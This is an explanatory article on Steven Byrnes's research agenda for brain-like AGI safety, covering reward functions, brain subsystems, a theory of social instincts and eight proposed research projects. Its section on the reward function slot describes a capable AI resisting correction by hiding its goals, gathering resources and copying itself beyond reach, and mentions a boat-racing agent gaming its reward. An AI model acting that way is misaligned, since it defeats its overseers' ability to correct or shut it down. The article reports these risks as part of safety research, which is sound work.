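# Research Proposals for Making Brain-Like AGI Safe

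## Brain-like AGI and the problem the proposals address

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns and makes decisions on the same principles as the human brain. The main work on making it safe is *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a book-length series of posts by Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California. Byrnes has revised the series several times, with a large update in January 2026. He considers using such a system safely an open technical problem, and he ends the series with a list of research projects that he thinks would help solve it.

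### What counts as brain-like AGI

Byrnes uses “AGI” to mean an AI that can do what people do, individually and in groups: work things out, make plans and replace them when they fail, and invent new science and technology. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, his announcement of the January 2026 update, his benchmark is writing a business plan, founding the company and growing it over years to a billion dollars of annual revenue, all without human intervention. He judged that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, fell far short of this, however well they did on hard exam questions. He doesn't say exactly where AGI begins because he has never found a precise threshold useful.

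"Brain-like" describes the algorithm, which could run on ordinary chips. Builders could arrive at it by studying brains or by discovering the same methods independently in AI research. Byrnes thinks they could build a brain-like AGI without being able to explain an adult brain, much as a programmer can train an image classifier without being able to explain what its hundred million trained parameters do. They could also leave out many things the brain contains that an AGI doesn't need, such as the brainstem's program for vomiting.

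A language model learns mainly by predicting text that people wrote, and Byrnes attributes its abilities overwhelmingly to that imitation. Its developers then typically fix its parameters and release it. A brain-like AGI would keep learning for as long as it ran, as a person does. It would build a world-model from its own experience, a vast store of concepts and predictions that nobody has labelled, and use that model to plan. Its goals would come from a reward function, which is code that scores what happens. The difference is partly one of degree, since developers also train language models with rewards, and people disagree about whether those models will reach AGI first. Byrnes claims that imitation makes language models comparatively easy to keep well behaved, and that this advantage will not carry over to a system that learns mostly from reward.

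### Reward, value and planning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a score. Byrnes illustrates it with a person who feels cold, walks upstairs and puts on a sweater.

Suppose the reward function gives 10 points when the sweater goes on and nothing at any other moment. During the climb, then, no reward arrives, and something else has to keep the person moving. That something is the value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come. A standard way to learn it, temporal difference learning, nudges each estimate towards whatever came next:

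V(now) ← V(now) + α × [r + V(next) − V(now)]

Here r is the reward received on the way to the next moment and α is the learning rate, say one half. All values start at zero. After the first trip, the value of being on the stairs is 5, and the value of standing downstairs about to climb is still 0. After the second trip the two values are 7.5 and 2.5, and after the third they are 8.75 and 5. With enough trips both approach 10, so the person sets off willingly even though the reward is half a minute away.

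Planning also requires a model of the world, such as knowing that the stairs lead to the bedroom and the sweater is in the drawer. The learner can use this model to imagine its options and compare their predicted value before acting. If the person remembers that the sweater is in the wash, the plan to climb the stairs loses its appeal before they make the trip. Model-based reinforcement learning combines learning from reward with planning that uses a learned model.

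Byrnes uses that phrase loosely. He thinks the brain runs a version that differs from the textbook one and that nobody has yet invented in software. Rewards in the brain depend partly on what the animal is thinking, whereas textbook rewards depend only on the situation and the action. The brain also learns faster. In the numerical example above, value moved back one step per trip. If each step lasts a third of a second, a person learning this way would need around ten million holidays before learning to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes's explanation is that the thought "I'm getting my sweater" stays active from the bottom of the stairs until the sweater is on, so one good outcome can attach value to the whole idea.

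Safety depends heavily on the reward function. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, becomes very good at chess if it gets points for winning, but the same algorithm would become very good at losing if it got points for that. Byrnes adds that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. He uses this example to argue against people who expect a sufficiently clever system to reason its way to a concern for justice.

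### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

If the brain is a reinforcement learner, it must have a reward function. Byrnes locates it by dividing the brain into two parts. In the third post of the series, *Two subsystems*, he assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume to the Learning Subsystem, which consists of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few other parts. These start life with an architecture and learning rules, but their outputs are useless to the animal at first and improve only through experience. The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes compares its contents to what programmers call business logic, meaning specific instructions for specific situations. For example, it causes goosebumps when the animal is cold, and when the animal is underfed, it produces a feeling of hunger, starts rewarding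 the cortex for getting food, and reduces growth and fertility.

On this account, a human cortex and a squirrel cortex run roughly similar learning algorithms, and rewards steer the two animals toward different goals. In Byrnes's admittedly simplified example, a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* makes the same division between learning and rewards and likens the newborn cortex to an untrained neural network, though many evolutionary psychologists would reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

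The division leaves a problem about how the two parts communicate. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, since such a shape is often a diving bird. The mouse's genome cannot wire the running-away circuit to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and nothing fixes in advance which of its neurons will represent birds. Instead, the genome wires the circuit to the superior colliculus, a separate visual system in the brainstem. That solution cannot work for debt, school grades or soy sauce, which exist in the brain only as learned patterns in the cortex, yet people do lie awake over debt. Here, the symbol grounding problem is how hardwired circuits can respond to learned concepts when the circuits' designer could not know where those concepts would be stored or what they would mean.

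Byrnes's solution is the Thought Assessor, a learned predictor that translates activity in the cortex into signals the hardwired circuits can use. He places these predictors mostly in the striatum and nearby regions, including part of the amygdala. A mouth that waters at the thought of a cracker shows how one would work:

1. A salty cracker lands on the tongue. A hardwired brainstem circuit detects the salt and triggers salivation, with no learning involved.
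2. Meanwhile the cortex is active in its own way, and one of the active patterns is the one that has come to stand for "cracker". Copies of these signals go to the Thought Assessor for salivation.
3. The Thought Assessor also receives the brainstem's salivation signal and treats it as the right answer. It adjusts its connections so that, next time, the cracker pattern will produce the same output a fraction of a second early.
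4. Later the person picks up a cracker, or merely thinks of one. The pattern becomes active and the Thought Assessor sends its prediction of salivation down to the brainstem.
5. The brainstem has no direct evidence for or against food at this point, so its circuit passes the prediction through, and the mouth waters.
6. If no food arrives for long enough, the hardwired circuit overrides the prediction and shuts the saliva off. The mismatch retrains the Thought Assessor.

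At no stage did the genome need to specify where the brain would store "cracker", or that crackers exist.

Byrnes supposes that the brain runs hundreds or thousands of these predictors in parallel, each for a different response, such as tears, goosebumps or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. Together they reduce any thought, however abstract, to a scorecard with a fixed set of entries. One entry estimates the thought's valence, meaning whether it is good or bad all things considered, and is roughly the value function from the previous example. A thought persists and can drive action if its valence is positive, but fades and is replaced by the cortex if its valence is negative.

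The hardwired circuits can also use other scorecard entries to override the valence guess. Suppose an animal has learned to dread a very salty taste and then becomes short of salt. Its valence guess is still negative, but a different Thought Assessor predicts salt, and the Steering Subsystem combines that prediction with the body's deficit and marks the situation as good. A single running total of past rewards could not produce this change, so Byrnes treats the scorecard as a value function with many dimensions.

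Crackers are an easy case because the predictor can learn the right answer from the tongue's signals. Reactions to a friend's humiliation are much harder to explain, because no sense organ detects how the friend feels. Byrnes regards explaining such reactions as one of the most important open problems on his list.

### The reward function slot

The developers of a brain-like AGI will have to write their own Steering Subsystem. Their source code will contain what Byrnes calls a "reward function slot", and they can put anything in it.

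Byrnes expects developers to choose an AGI's innate drives badly, and the post on the two subsystems explains why. They will include some drives because the system would not work without them. The most likely is curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps also a pull towards human speech and activity. Developers who only want capability have no need to include human social instincts, the innate drives behind compassion, guilt and a sense of fairness, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of them and are still intelligent. Nobody currently knows how to write these instincts down, either. Developers could also add any other drive they think of, such as increasing a company's bank balance or inventing a better solar cell. "Do whatever my supervisor wants" would belong in this last group, but nobody knows how to write that either. On Byrnes's account, an AGI with curiosity,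 a commercial target and no social instincts would be indifferent to whether people live or die.

Developers already deal with bad reward functions every day. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for example, an AI agent scored points by spinning in circles instead of racing. Developers fix such problems with what Byrnes calls the usual agent debugging loop. They train the agent and look at what it does, and if that is wrong, they switch it off, edit the reward or the environment, and train again. This loop explains how reinforcement learning can produce so many good results even though nobody knows how to specify a goal without loopholes.

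The loop also depends on the developer seeing the fault and being able to switch the agent off. An AI that plans well enough in the real world will treat being corrected as an obstacle to its plan and prepare for it, just as a person who suspects the cafeteria will be closed packs a lunch. It might hide its goals, gather resources and copy itself somewhere out of reach. It needs no hatred or survival instinct to do this. Byrnes concludes that demonstrations and profits could keep improving for years without any progress on the underlying problem, until the AI is capable enough that the loop fails, and that the failure would then be catastrophic and irreversible.

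The argument rests on how planning works, and no experiment on a brain-like AGI can test it yet. A sceptic can reasonably reply that weaker systems would make clumsy attempts at deception first, and that developers would heed the warning. The sceptic may be right, but developers who spotted a bad motive would still need to work out how to write a good one. It is also possible to accept the brain theory without accepting the danger. Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and entrepreneur, holds a similar view of the two subsystems but denies that catastrophic AGI accidents are a risk.

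Byrnes does not think that every powerful AI must resist correction. Very different goals tend to require the same means, such as money and staying switched on. This tendency is called instrumental convergence, and he attributes it to preferences about the state of the world weeks, months or years ahead. An AGI without such preferences would be harmless, but he expects it to achieve little and to lose out to a competitor's AGI that had them. People have a mixture of long-term goals and other kinds of preferences, and human societies still developed science and a world economy. A brain-like AGI could have a similar mixture, but nobody knows how to produce it reliably.

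Neither interpretability nor a careful upbringing looks like a dependable substitute for a well-designed reward function. Interpretability, the study of what trained networks represent internally, might expose a bad motive before it did harm. Byrnes supports this work but gives reasons not to count on it. Some knowledge is hard to describe, such as a gifted salesperson's feel for a customer. A world-model could hold millions of entries that each need careful study, and it would keep changing as the AGI learned. A firm that kept pausing its system to check would also fall behind one that did not. As for upbringing, programmers could choose the training environment carefully, but the AGI would eventually leave it and go on learning in a world they do not control. It could then lose what it was taught, much as grown children in a distant city drop habits their parents worked hard to instil.

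### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

Byrnes uses "alignment" for the challenge of building an AGI that has the motivations its designers intended, whatever those are. Other researchers include a particular intention in the definition, such as obedience to a supervisor or the shared values of humanity. He leaves the choice open because he thinks nobody has yet settled which motivations an AGI ought to have. The twelfth post of the series, *Two paths forward*, describes two broad routes that differ on this point.

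A controlled AGI is one that wants a particular thing its designers chose. That could be broad ("make the world a better place"), narrow ("design a better solar cell without causing catastrophic side-effects") or simply obedience. The designers would use the reward function, interpretability and any other methods that worked to make the AGI want it. Most existing proposals for AGI safety take this approach.

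A social-instinct AGI has a reward function modelled on human social instincts. Researchers would work out which circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem give rise to compassion and moral feeling, probably remove the parts behind spite and lust for power, and build the rest into the AGI's reward function. They would not know in detail what goals the AGI ended up with. Their confidence in it would come from knowing how those goals formed, through the same process that leads people to behave decently some of the time.

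Byrnes is somewhat more optimistic about the social-instinct route, because humans show that such drives can produce kindness, while there is no natural example of a controlled AGI. The human example is limited evidence, however, because an AGI with an incomplete copy of the instincts, no human body and perhaps ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain could hold would be far outside the human range, and nobody could simply infer its character from ours. Byrnes recommends working on both routes for now, since neither is known to be feasible and further study will clarify their merits. Designers could also combine them, for instance by adding social instincts to a task-driven AGI as a safeguard against wildly unexpected behaviour.

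### Byrnes's eight open problems

The series ends with research projects that would advance one or both routes. The 2022 list had seven, and Byrnes added reward function design as the eighth in January 2026. The titles below are shortened versions of his.

| Group | Project | What it would involve | Stars (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like normal neuroscience | "Is Steve full of crap when he talks about neuroscience?" | Check whether the two-subsystem theory is true | 3 |
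| Looks like normal neuroscience | Reverse-engineer human social instincts | Find the innate circuits behind social and moral behaviour and work out what they compute | 5 |
| Looks like normal computer science | Human-legible world-model | Build a huge open-source web of knowledge that people can read, as an aid to understanding an AGI's own | 3 |
| Looks like normal computer science | Secure sandbox for AGIs | Make an easy-to-use environment where an untrained AGI can learn without escaping or doing damage | 3 |
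| Looks like normal computer science | Reward function design | Study what reward functions should contain, where the field has mostly studied how to maximise them | 4 (5 if aimed at alignment) |
| Explicitly about AGI | Edge cases, conservatism and concept extrapolation | Get an AGI to extend a concept such as "helpful" to strange new cases in ways its designers would endorse | 5 |
| Explicitly about AGI | Prove anything about meaning in a learned world-model | Establish rigorously what the unlabelled entries in an AGI's world-model refer to, and so what it wants | 5 |
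| Explicitly about AGI | Solve the whole problem | Join the pieces into one plausible plan and find what is missing | 5 |

The projects are grouped this way so that a researcher whose employer or thesis committee thinks AGI safety is silly can work on the first five without bringing it up.

The stars reflect Byrnes's enthusiasm and combine considerations that a funder would want to separate. The project on proofs gets five, although he concedes it may be intractable, because success would give complete confidence about what an AGI was trying to do. The human-legible world-model gets three, partly because he sees perhaps a 50% chance that future AGI programmers would not use it or would gain little from having an excellent one instead of a mediocre one. Checking the neuroscience also gets three, even though he says he would throw out the rest of the series if the theory turned out to be wrong.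 The sandbox gets three mostly because he does not know much about sandboxes.

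## Finding out how human social instincts work

Byrnes has spent years working on the human social instincts project, one of the eight. He wants to describe what each circuit behind these instincts computes, in enough detail to write it as code. In *My AGI safety research* (2024), a review of his year's work, he imagines developers whose usual debugging loop has stopped working and who go looking for a better reward function. He wants them to find a literature with workable ideas.

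Byrnes's impression is that neuroscientists have published many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards, but practically none that directly study its reward function. The reward function determines what earns a reward in the first place. He points out that experimenters can study learning without knowing much about it, because they need only one thing that rats like and one that they dislike, such as cheese and electric shocks. Some biology does bear on the reward function indirectly, such as research on how the hypothalamus controls mating. Byrnes thinks the contents of the reward function matter much more for safety than how the brain learns from rewards, and that the parts behind moral feeling matter most.

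### Shame before an admired colleague

Suppose a researcher hears that a colleague she admires has found an elementary mistake in her new paper, and she blushes. Hardwired circuits produce the blush, but a sentence about someone who isn't there triggered it. Her cortex had to learn who he is, what counts as an elementary mistake and what it means that he noticed. If the sentence had named a colleague she thinks is a fool, she might not have blushed. The two sentences differ by one name and involve the same kinds of data, so a fixed wire from one region of the cortex to the blushing circuit could not make her blush at one and not the other.

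Social drives pose a symbol grounding problem. Signals from the tongue correct the Thought Assessor for salivation, but no sense organ detects a colleague's disappointment, so a Thought Assessor for shame seems to have no such signal to learn from.

The thirteenth post of Byrnes's series, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), only sketched the kinds of algorithm that might overcome this problem. He gave a fuller answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), and posted the third preprint version on the open research repository Zenodo in May 2026.

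### Reading another person's feelings

The hypothesis starts with crude innate circuits in the brainstem that detect other people by their faces, voices, touch and gait. These detectors rely on simple patterns and make mistakes, much as an innate spider detector will also respond to a centipede. Byrnes proposes that they all trigger a single signal, which he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). He is confident that something like this signal exists, because nearly all animals innately treat their own species differently in mating, fighting and parenting. Thought Assessors learn to predict the signal, so it can also come on when a person is just thinking about somebody.

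He then needs a way for hardwired circuits to influence what the Thought Assessors learn. In his example, someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. If learning linked the fright to whatever was in mind, the person would come to fear Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem forces attention onto the spider, and that the relevant Thought Assessor learns only while attention is on what the eyes see. The hardwired circuits can therefore affect what the cortex is processing and when learning happens, even though they cannot interpret the cortex's contents.

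The central step uses the same two controls. Imagine an employee whose boss, Zoe, walks in looking stressed:

1. The innate detectors respond to Zoe, and the conspecific signal comes on. The employee's attention goes to her.
2. For a fraction of a second, the signal also withdraws attention from the employee's own bodily sensations. The part of the cortex that models feelings normally has to match those sensations, and now it doesn't.
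3. That part settles on whatever fits the rest of the current thought, which is about Zoe. The pattern for "stressed" becomes active.
4. A Thought Assessor reads the pattern and outputs a stress signal. It learned to do this earlier, from occasions when the employee was attending to their own body and was stressed themselves.
5. Because the conspecific signal is on, hardwired circuits can use the output as a measure of how Zoe seems to feel.

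The employee's own body therefore supplied the right answers that seemed to be missing. Learning also has to stop while the Thought Assessor briefly responds to Zoe's feelings. Otherwise it would gradually learn to ignore Zoe's stress, which is a poor guide to the employee's own.

A separate Thought Assessor uses what the employee sees to learn that meetings with Zoe tend to be stressful for the employee. The hardwired circuits can then receive information about both how the meeting feels to the employee and how Zoe seems to feel.

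Byrnes calls the process a transient empathetic simulation, though he thinks even that term may overstate it, since the employee need not imagine being Zoe. The process also covers only feelings. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the employee can work out what she sees, but the hardwired circuits have no innate category for saxophones and can't use the information. On this account, social instincts can respond directly to what other people seem to feel, but not directly to what they see or believe. Byrnes thinks this matches everyday experience.

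### The compassion and spite circuit

The circuit he builds from these parts turns another person's apparent feelings into a reward or a punishment for the observer.

| Part of the circuit | What it represents | Hardwired or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Input: thinking of a conspecific | Whether another person is on one's mind | Hardwired detectors, extended by learned predictions |
| Input: apparent pleasure or displeasure | How that person seems to feel | Learned from one's own feelings |
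| Input: friend or enemy | Whether the person is on one's side | Hardwired signal, extended by learned predictions |
| Input: a brief jump in arousal | How much is at stake with this person | Innate triggers, such as the other person's height, plus learning |
| Output: reward or punishment | Whether the thought feels good or bad | Hardwired combination of the inputs |

Byrnes draws diagrams and gives no equation, but the simplest reading of them is a product that applies whenever the conspecific signal is on:

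reward = arousal × friendship × apparent pleasure

Friendship is negative for an enemy, and apparent pleasure is negative for someone in distress. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a boss and a neighbour both have a friendship value of 0.5, and both are upset, with an apparent pleasure of −1. Dealing with the boss is high-stakes, so arousal is 0.8 and the reward is −0.4. Arousal with the neighbour is only 0.2, so the reward is −0.1. If an enemy as important as the boss, with a friendship value of −0.5, were equally upset, the reward would be +0.4, which is schadenfreude.

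How the brain decides who is a friend is mostly unexplained. Byrnes suggests that the brain gradually comes to classify someone as a friend when good things happen around them, as when they bring food to a hungry person, and he expects many other innate circuits to contribute too. He guesses that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of cells that inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do, but nobody has identified the friend or enemy group.

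Two rat experiments that Byrnes cites offer some indirect support. In one, rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. In the other, they freed only the trapped rats they were friendly towards. He concedes that a simpler mechanism, such as an innate reward for hearing a happy squeak, could explain both results. He found no evidence on whether rats will go out of their way to harm a rat they dislike.

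Byrnes was surprised to find that the circuit might also explain why people want to be liked. Eye contact is one of its strongest triggers, and a person who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. The same is true when somebody turns around, says hello or taps a shoulder. So a person's circuit would often fire when someone else's pleasure or displeasure is about them.

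In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about you. Sympathy Reward comes from the feelings of friends who are not thinking about you, and Approval Reward from the feelings of friends who are. The equivalents for enemies are Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, and Provocation Reward makes people want to pick fights. The names describe common situations in which one circuit fires, so researchers should not expect to find four separate circuits.

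### Sympathy Reward, compassion and looking away

Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. It gives people a motive to help, and Byrnes thinks it also explains much of the appeal of general principles such as preventing suffering.

Psychologists have long argued about whether a person who helps in order to feel better is really compassionate. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the psychologist Dan Batson defends the hypothesis that concern for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. Byrnes's account can accommodate this claim because he distinguishes reward from desire. Reward is a signal that trains the brain, and the person comes to want whatever they were thinking about when it arrived.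 If they were thinking "my friend is all right", they can come to want their friend to be all right for its own sake.

But the same reward also trains people to avoid the unpleasant feeling, which they can do without helping anyone. Byrnes lists five ways sympathy can fail, each of which changes one of the circuit's inputs and makes the feeling go away. People can avoid thinking about the sufferer. They can attend to a deformity instead of a face, or think of the sufferer as a kind of automaton, so that the conspecific signal stays off. They can also come to see the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or convince themselves that the sufferer is doing fine.

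Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues note in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* that hostile emotions can promote dehumanization. Byrnes's account includes hostility but, unusually, adds that people who start out caring may also dehumanize a sufferer, because caring hurts. He then has to explain why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend. His answers include love, the pleasure of being seen as compassionate, and anxiety, which makes it hard to look away.

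Sympathy can also extend too far. People sympathize with teddy bears, and Byrnes gives the example of Blake Lemoine, who tried to help Google's chatbot LaMDA. Strong sympathy for one person can lead someone to neglect others, or to relieve distress now in a way that makes things worse later.

### Approval Reward, pride and norms

Approval Reward makes it pleasant when people who matter to us feel good about us and painful when they feel bad about us. *Social drives 2* (2025) traces a wide range of behaviour to it. People seek credit and avoid blame, which can lead them to be helpful, but also to flatter the boss and hide a problem.

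Pride comes from imagining other people's approval. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans can get a little Approval Reward by wearing them and picturing how he looks to his friends. Byrnes thinks people do this constantly, often without noticing, and wouldn't be surprised if some did it 10,000 times a day. When an important person compliments one of his posts, he wants to reread it, and he suspects that he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

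On this account, people also follow norms for approval, which explains why they are selective about which norms they follow. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds, whose opinion matters to them, and ignore forty-year-olds. People enforce norms for approval too. A teenager who mocks a stranger's skinny jeans is showing his friends that he is on their side, or imagining that they can see him.

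A reader commenting on the post saw a gap in this last step. Mocking someone's jeans wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign of what the punisher values, so somebody must have started punishing for another reason. Byrnes replied with a two-stage explanation. Suppose Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone sees enough of this to learn that anger reveals what a person cares about. Later, someone who wants to impress a friend can get angry about something the friend dislikes. The reader found this plausible but still wanted to know what shifts Beth towards "enemy", and Byrnes admitted that he had not worked that out in detail.

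### Is status a goal in itself?

One school of thought holds that people help, conform and enforce norms ultimately to gain status, which they innately want. Byrnes used to hold something closer to this view. In 2023 he believed, without being certain, that humans have an innate status drive, and he then proposed a dedicated "drive to feel liked / admired". He now thinks that wanting to be admired is one effect of the compassion and spite circuit, and that there is no separate drive for prestige.

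Suppose someone brings Zoe good news. If prestige is the goal, the messenger looks forward to Zoe thinking more highly of them. If Byrnes is right, Zoe's pleasure at that moment is already rewarding, and any gain in standing is incidental. He calls the dispute minor because the two accounts predict more or less the same behaviour. It could matter more to someone copying the drive into a machine, since wanting Zoe to be pleased and wanting her to think well of you are different goals, which could lead to different behaviour in situations that people rarely meet.

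Byrnes once thought that people want approval from those they admire. He now thinks that how much they want someone's approval depends on how much seems to be at stake. For example, an employee can care a great deal about the opinion of a boss they only mildly like.

His account does leave room for one innate drive aimed at status, a drive for dominance. Researchers often distinguish dominance, which rests on fear, from prestige, which rests on admiration. For dominance, he proposes a parallel circuit that makes other people's fear or submission rewarding.

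### Laughter as a simpler case

*A Theory of Laughter* (2023) is a shorter example that makes it easier to see what a finished explanation would look like. It starts from the idea that laughter is a play signal, like a dog's play bow or the ultrasonic chirps of young rats when they wrestle. Play lets animals practise for dangerous situations, and the signal makes a mock fight less likely to turn into a real one. The idea is old, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* discusses it alongside three traditional theories, which explain humour by superiority, relief or incongruity.

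Byrnes adds a rule that a small group of neurons could carry out. If the hypothalamus and brainstem receive some evidence of danger along with stronger evidence of safety, the animal produces its play signal and feels livelier and less worried. "Danger" here includes anything important enough to raise the heart rate, such as embarrassment or a broken taboo.

Tickling fits the rule well. An unexpected touch on a vulnerable spot such as the neck is evidence of danger, and being among friends is evidence of safety. People can't tickle themselves because their own movements don't startle them, and they would scream if an attacker touched them the same way a friend does.

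Jokes need a longer explanation. Byrnes discusses one in which a hunter phones the emergency services because his friend has collapsed and may be dead. The operator tells him to make sure, and then hears a shot. A person hearing the joke switches between two meanings of "make sure", one from medical emergencies and one from hunting. Thoughts can change several times a second, but arousal takes a second or two to fade, so the evidence of danger from one thought can overlap with the evidence of safety from the other.

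The rule originally had a third condition, that the brain must have evidence of company. Byrnes included it partly because the psychologist Robert Provine had found that people laugh about thirty times less when alone. A test reader with autism said this did not match their experience. Byrnes later concluded that autistic people may often lack the relevant signal. The rule would then imply that they never laugh, so he removed the condition. Everyday evidence can therefore count against such a rule, although Byrnes could easily revise it to fit.

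In some experiments, rats without a cortex played much like other rats, which suggests that the cortex is not essential for play. But nobody has found the neurons that would carry out the rule. When researchers destroyed a small region of the hypothalamus called the parvafox nucleus, rats laughed less than a tenth as often. Byrnes still doubts that this nucleus is the laughter controller, because other studies link it to defence. The nucleus might supply the evidence of danger, or the operation might have damaged the real controller nearby.

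A reader commenting on *A Theory of Laughter* offered one competing explanation, that people laugh when they play with a way of seeing things while keeping some distance from it. This covers mock fighting and easily covers puns, where nothing seems to be at stake. Byrnes can answer that puns are arousing because they cause a moment of confusion. But he admits that words like "high-stakes" only approximate signals he cannot specify, and that a critic could fairly accuse him of special pleading.

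He acknowledges that none of this makes AGI safer directly. An AGI with this rule might laugh and still kill everyone. He treats laughter as practice for harder cases like compassion.

### Ways of working

When a reader asked how anyone would go about reverse-engineering social instincts, Byrnes named four ways:

- work out possible mechanisms from the armchair;
- read and evaluate existing theories;
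- read and evaluate existing data, mainly from neuroscience;
- run new experiments.

Most of his work falls under the first three, which don't require a lab. He has no neuroscience doctorate and doesn't think the work requires one, except for the experiments. He would leave those to academic groups. Neuroscience training teaches many facts about the hypothalamus, but he thinks it rarely connects them to reward functions or the symbol grounding problem.

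His own progress shows what theorizing can involve. For years he had a vague idea that brief simulations of other people's feelings were important, but he had no example of a drive that used one. In late 2023 he guessed that wanting to be admired might be such a drive. He then spent much of 2024 working out how status operates and following leads that mostly went nowhere, before he arrived at the circuit. He concedes that he could still get stuck on a question that the published research does not answer. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny groups of cells, each with its own job, and researchers have not yet measured most of them. Wiring maps and cell-by-cell experiments could provide those measurements.

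### Objections

The most obvious weakness is that nobody has tested the circuit. Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the Thought Assessors, and fairly confident about the way attention lets the brain read other people's feelings. He describes the specific drives as speculative and "oversimplified at best". His evidence is that the whole account fits with everyday life, evolution and what he knows of the brain.

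A reader of *Social drives 1* offered several cases that seem not to fit its account: people envy friends, pity wounded enemies and feel guilty about things nobody will ever discover. Byrnes replied that he no longer thinks envy is specifically social, and compared it to the frustration of missing one's usual juice at lunch because of a shortage. He said people can pity an enemy because a soldier can go from "enemy" to "friend" in their minds within a second, as their attention moves from his uniform to his wound. Guilt can persist, he said, because the gut reaction to being found out doesn't vanish when one knows that discovery is impossible.

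The reader found these answers sensible but couldn't tell whether they came from one consistent model or whether Byrnes was adding parts as he went. The reader proposed some psychological tests, but Byrnes doubted they would settle much because he could explain opposite results. If people with worse stage fright looked at the audience more, he could say eye contact caused the fear, and if they looked less, that they were avoiding it.

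Byrnes is right that such experiments are hard to interpret. But if a theory can explain either result, neither result is evidence for it. He acknowledges the risk of inventing explanations after the fact, and says he rarely has even two plausible hypotheses to compare. For now, it is best to treat the circuit as a detailed guess about what to look for. Even if it is wrong, trying to find out what social instincts compute still makes sense.

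Human social instincts may also have no simple core. The circuit is attractive because it accounts for compassion, pride and norm-following together, but Byrnes says there could just as well have been two, three or seven circuits for the same behaviour. He already expects separate ones for play, loneliness, love, lust and the desire to be feared. If human decency depends on dozens of these interacting, a correct explanation of one circuit might give developers little they could use. Byrnes replies that the work would be tedious but possible, because the individual circuits are relatively simple and the genome specifies them. However, he has not shown which of them are necessary for decency.

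Finally, some neuroscientists doubt that the brain has a separate reward signal. Supporters of active inference, a theory developed mainly by Karl Friston, say that animals act to make their predictions come true. Byrnes regards reward learning as widely accepted, and points out that people who touch a hot stove don't do it again. Both sides can explain this, so it doesn't settle the question. But an animal in Friston's theory still needs some innate expectations, such as being warm and fed, and a theorist would have to explain how such an expectation could be about a friend's feelings. The symbol grounding problem would remain even if Byrnes were wrong that a circuit turns those feelings into reward.

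## Testing the brain theory and mapping reward circuits

Byrnes's account of social instincts assumes that the cortex learns its concepts within a lifetime. If evolution had instead placed a concept of "friend" at a fixed spot in the cortex, the genome could wire a reward circuit directly to it, and much of the symbol grounding problem would go away. One of his eight proposed projects is therefore a careful outside check of his neuroscience.

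A second proposal, the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative, would spend $150 million to map the connectomes of five small mammal brains. A connectome is a complete wiring diagram of a brain's cells and synapses, and researchers would search these diagrams for the circuits that produce rewards. The check on Byrnes's theory can start sooner because much of the relevant evidence already exists.

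### What "learning from scratch" means

In the second post of his series, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes defines "learning from scratch" to mean that the Learning Subsystem's early outputs help the animal no more often than random outputs would, much as a blank flash drive holds no useful data. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain's volume, and the cerebellum about another 10%.

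Byrnes's hypothesis allows for a lot of innate structure. The genome can specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns and at what age. Byrnes says that even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would fit his hypothesis. A patch of cortex that usefully recognises snakes before it has learned anything would not fit.

Byrnes also thinks that the hypothalamus and brainstem can change. For example, when a mouse wins a fight, a connection in its hypothalamus strengthens, and a mouse with many wins becomes more aggressive. Byrnes likens this to a counter in a computer program. The counter stores one number, whereas a learning algorithm may adjust millions, and making the counter bigger would not make it more useful. He admits that a mechanism could in principle fall between the two, but says that every real example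 he has seen is clearly one or the other.

A reader of the post doubted that anyone could separate setting up the brain from training it. Neurons migrate, form synapses and lose some of them over a long period, and the senses start sending signals before this has finished. Byrnes accepts that learning may begin in the womb, so his hypothesis doesn't depend on it starting at birth. But early learning makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a newborn's skill might already be learned.

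### Who accepts it and who doesn't

Byrnes isn't sure whether his view is mainstream. He has published a roundup of opinion, but he calls it a caricature, and much of it is his guesses about what people would say. Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, has explicitly endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes expects Jeff Hawkins to agree with most of his view, since Hawkins also separates a learning "new brain" from an "old brain". The closest match Byrnes has found is a 2017 book by George Ellis and Mark Solms, which draws a similar boundary between "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains.

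The clearest opponents are evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who hold that natural selection built many specialised modules into the mind. Byrnes also expects disagreement from Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who models human thought as probabilistic programs. The opponents' case rests largely on how early certain abilities appear in children and young animals, and how little experience those abilities seem to require.

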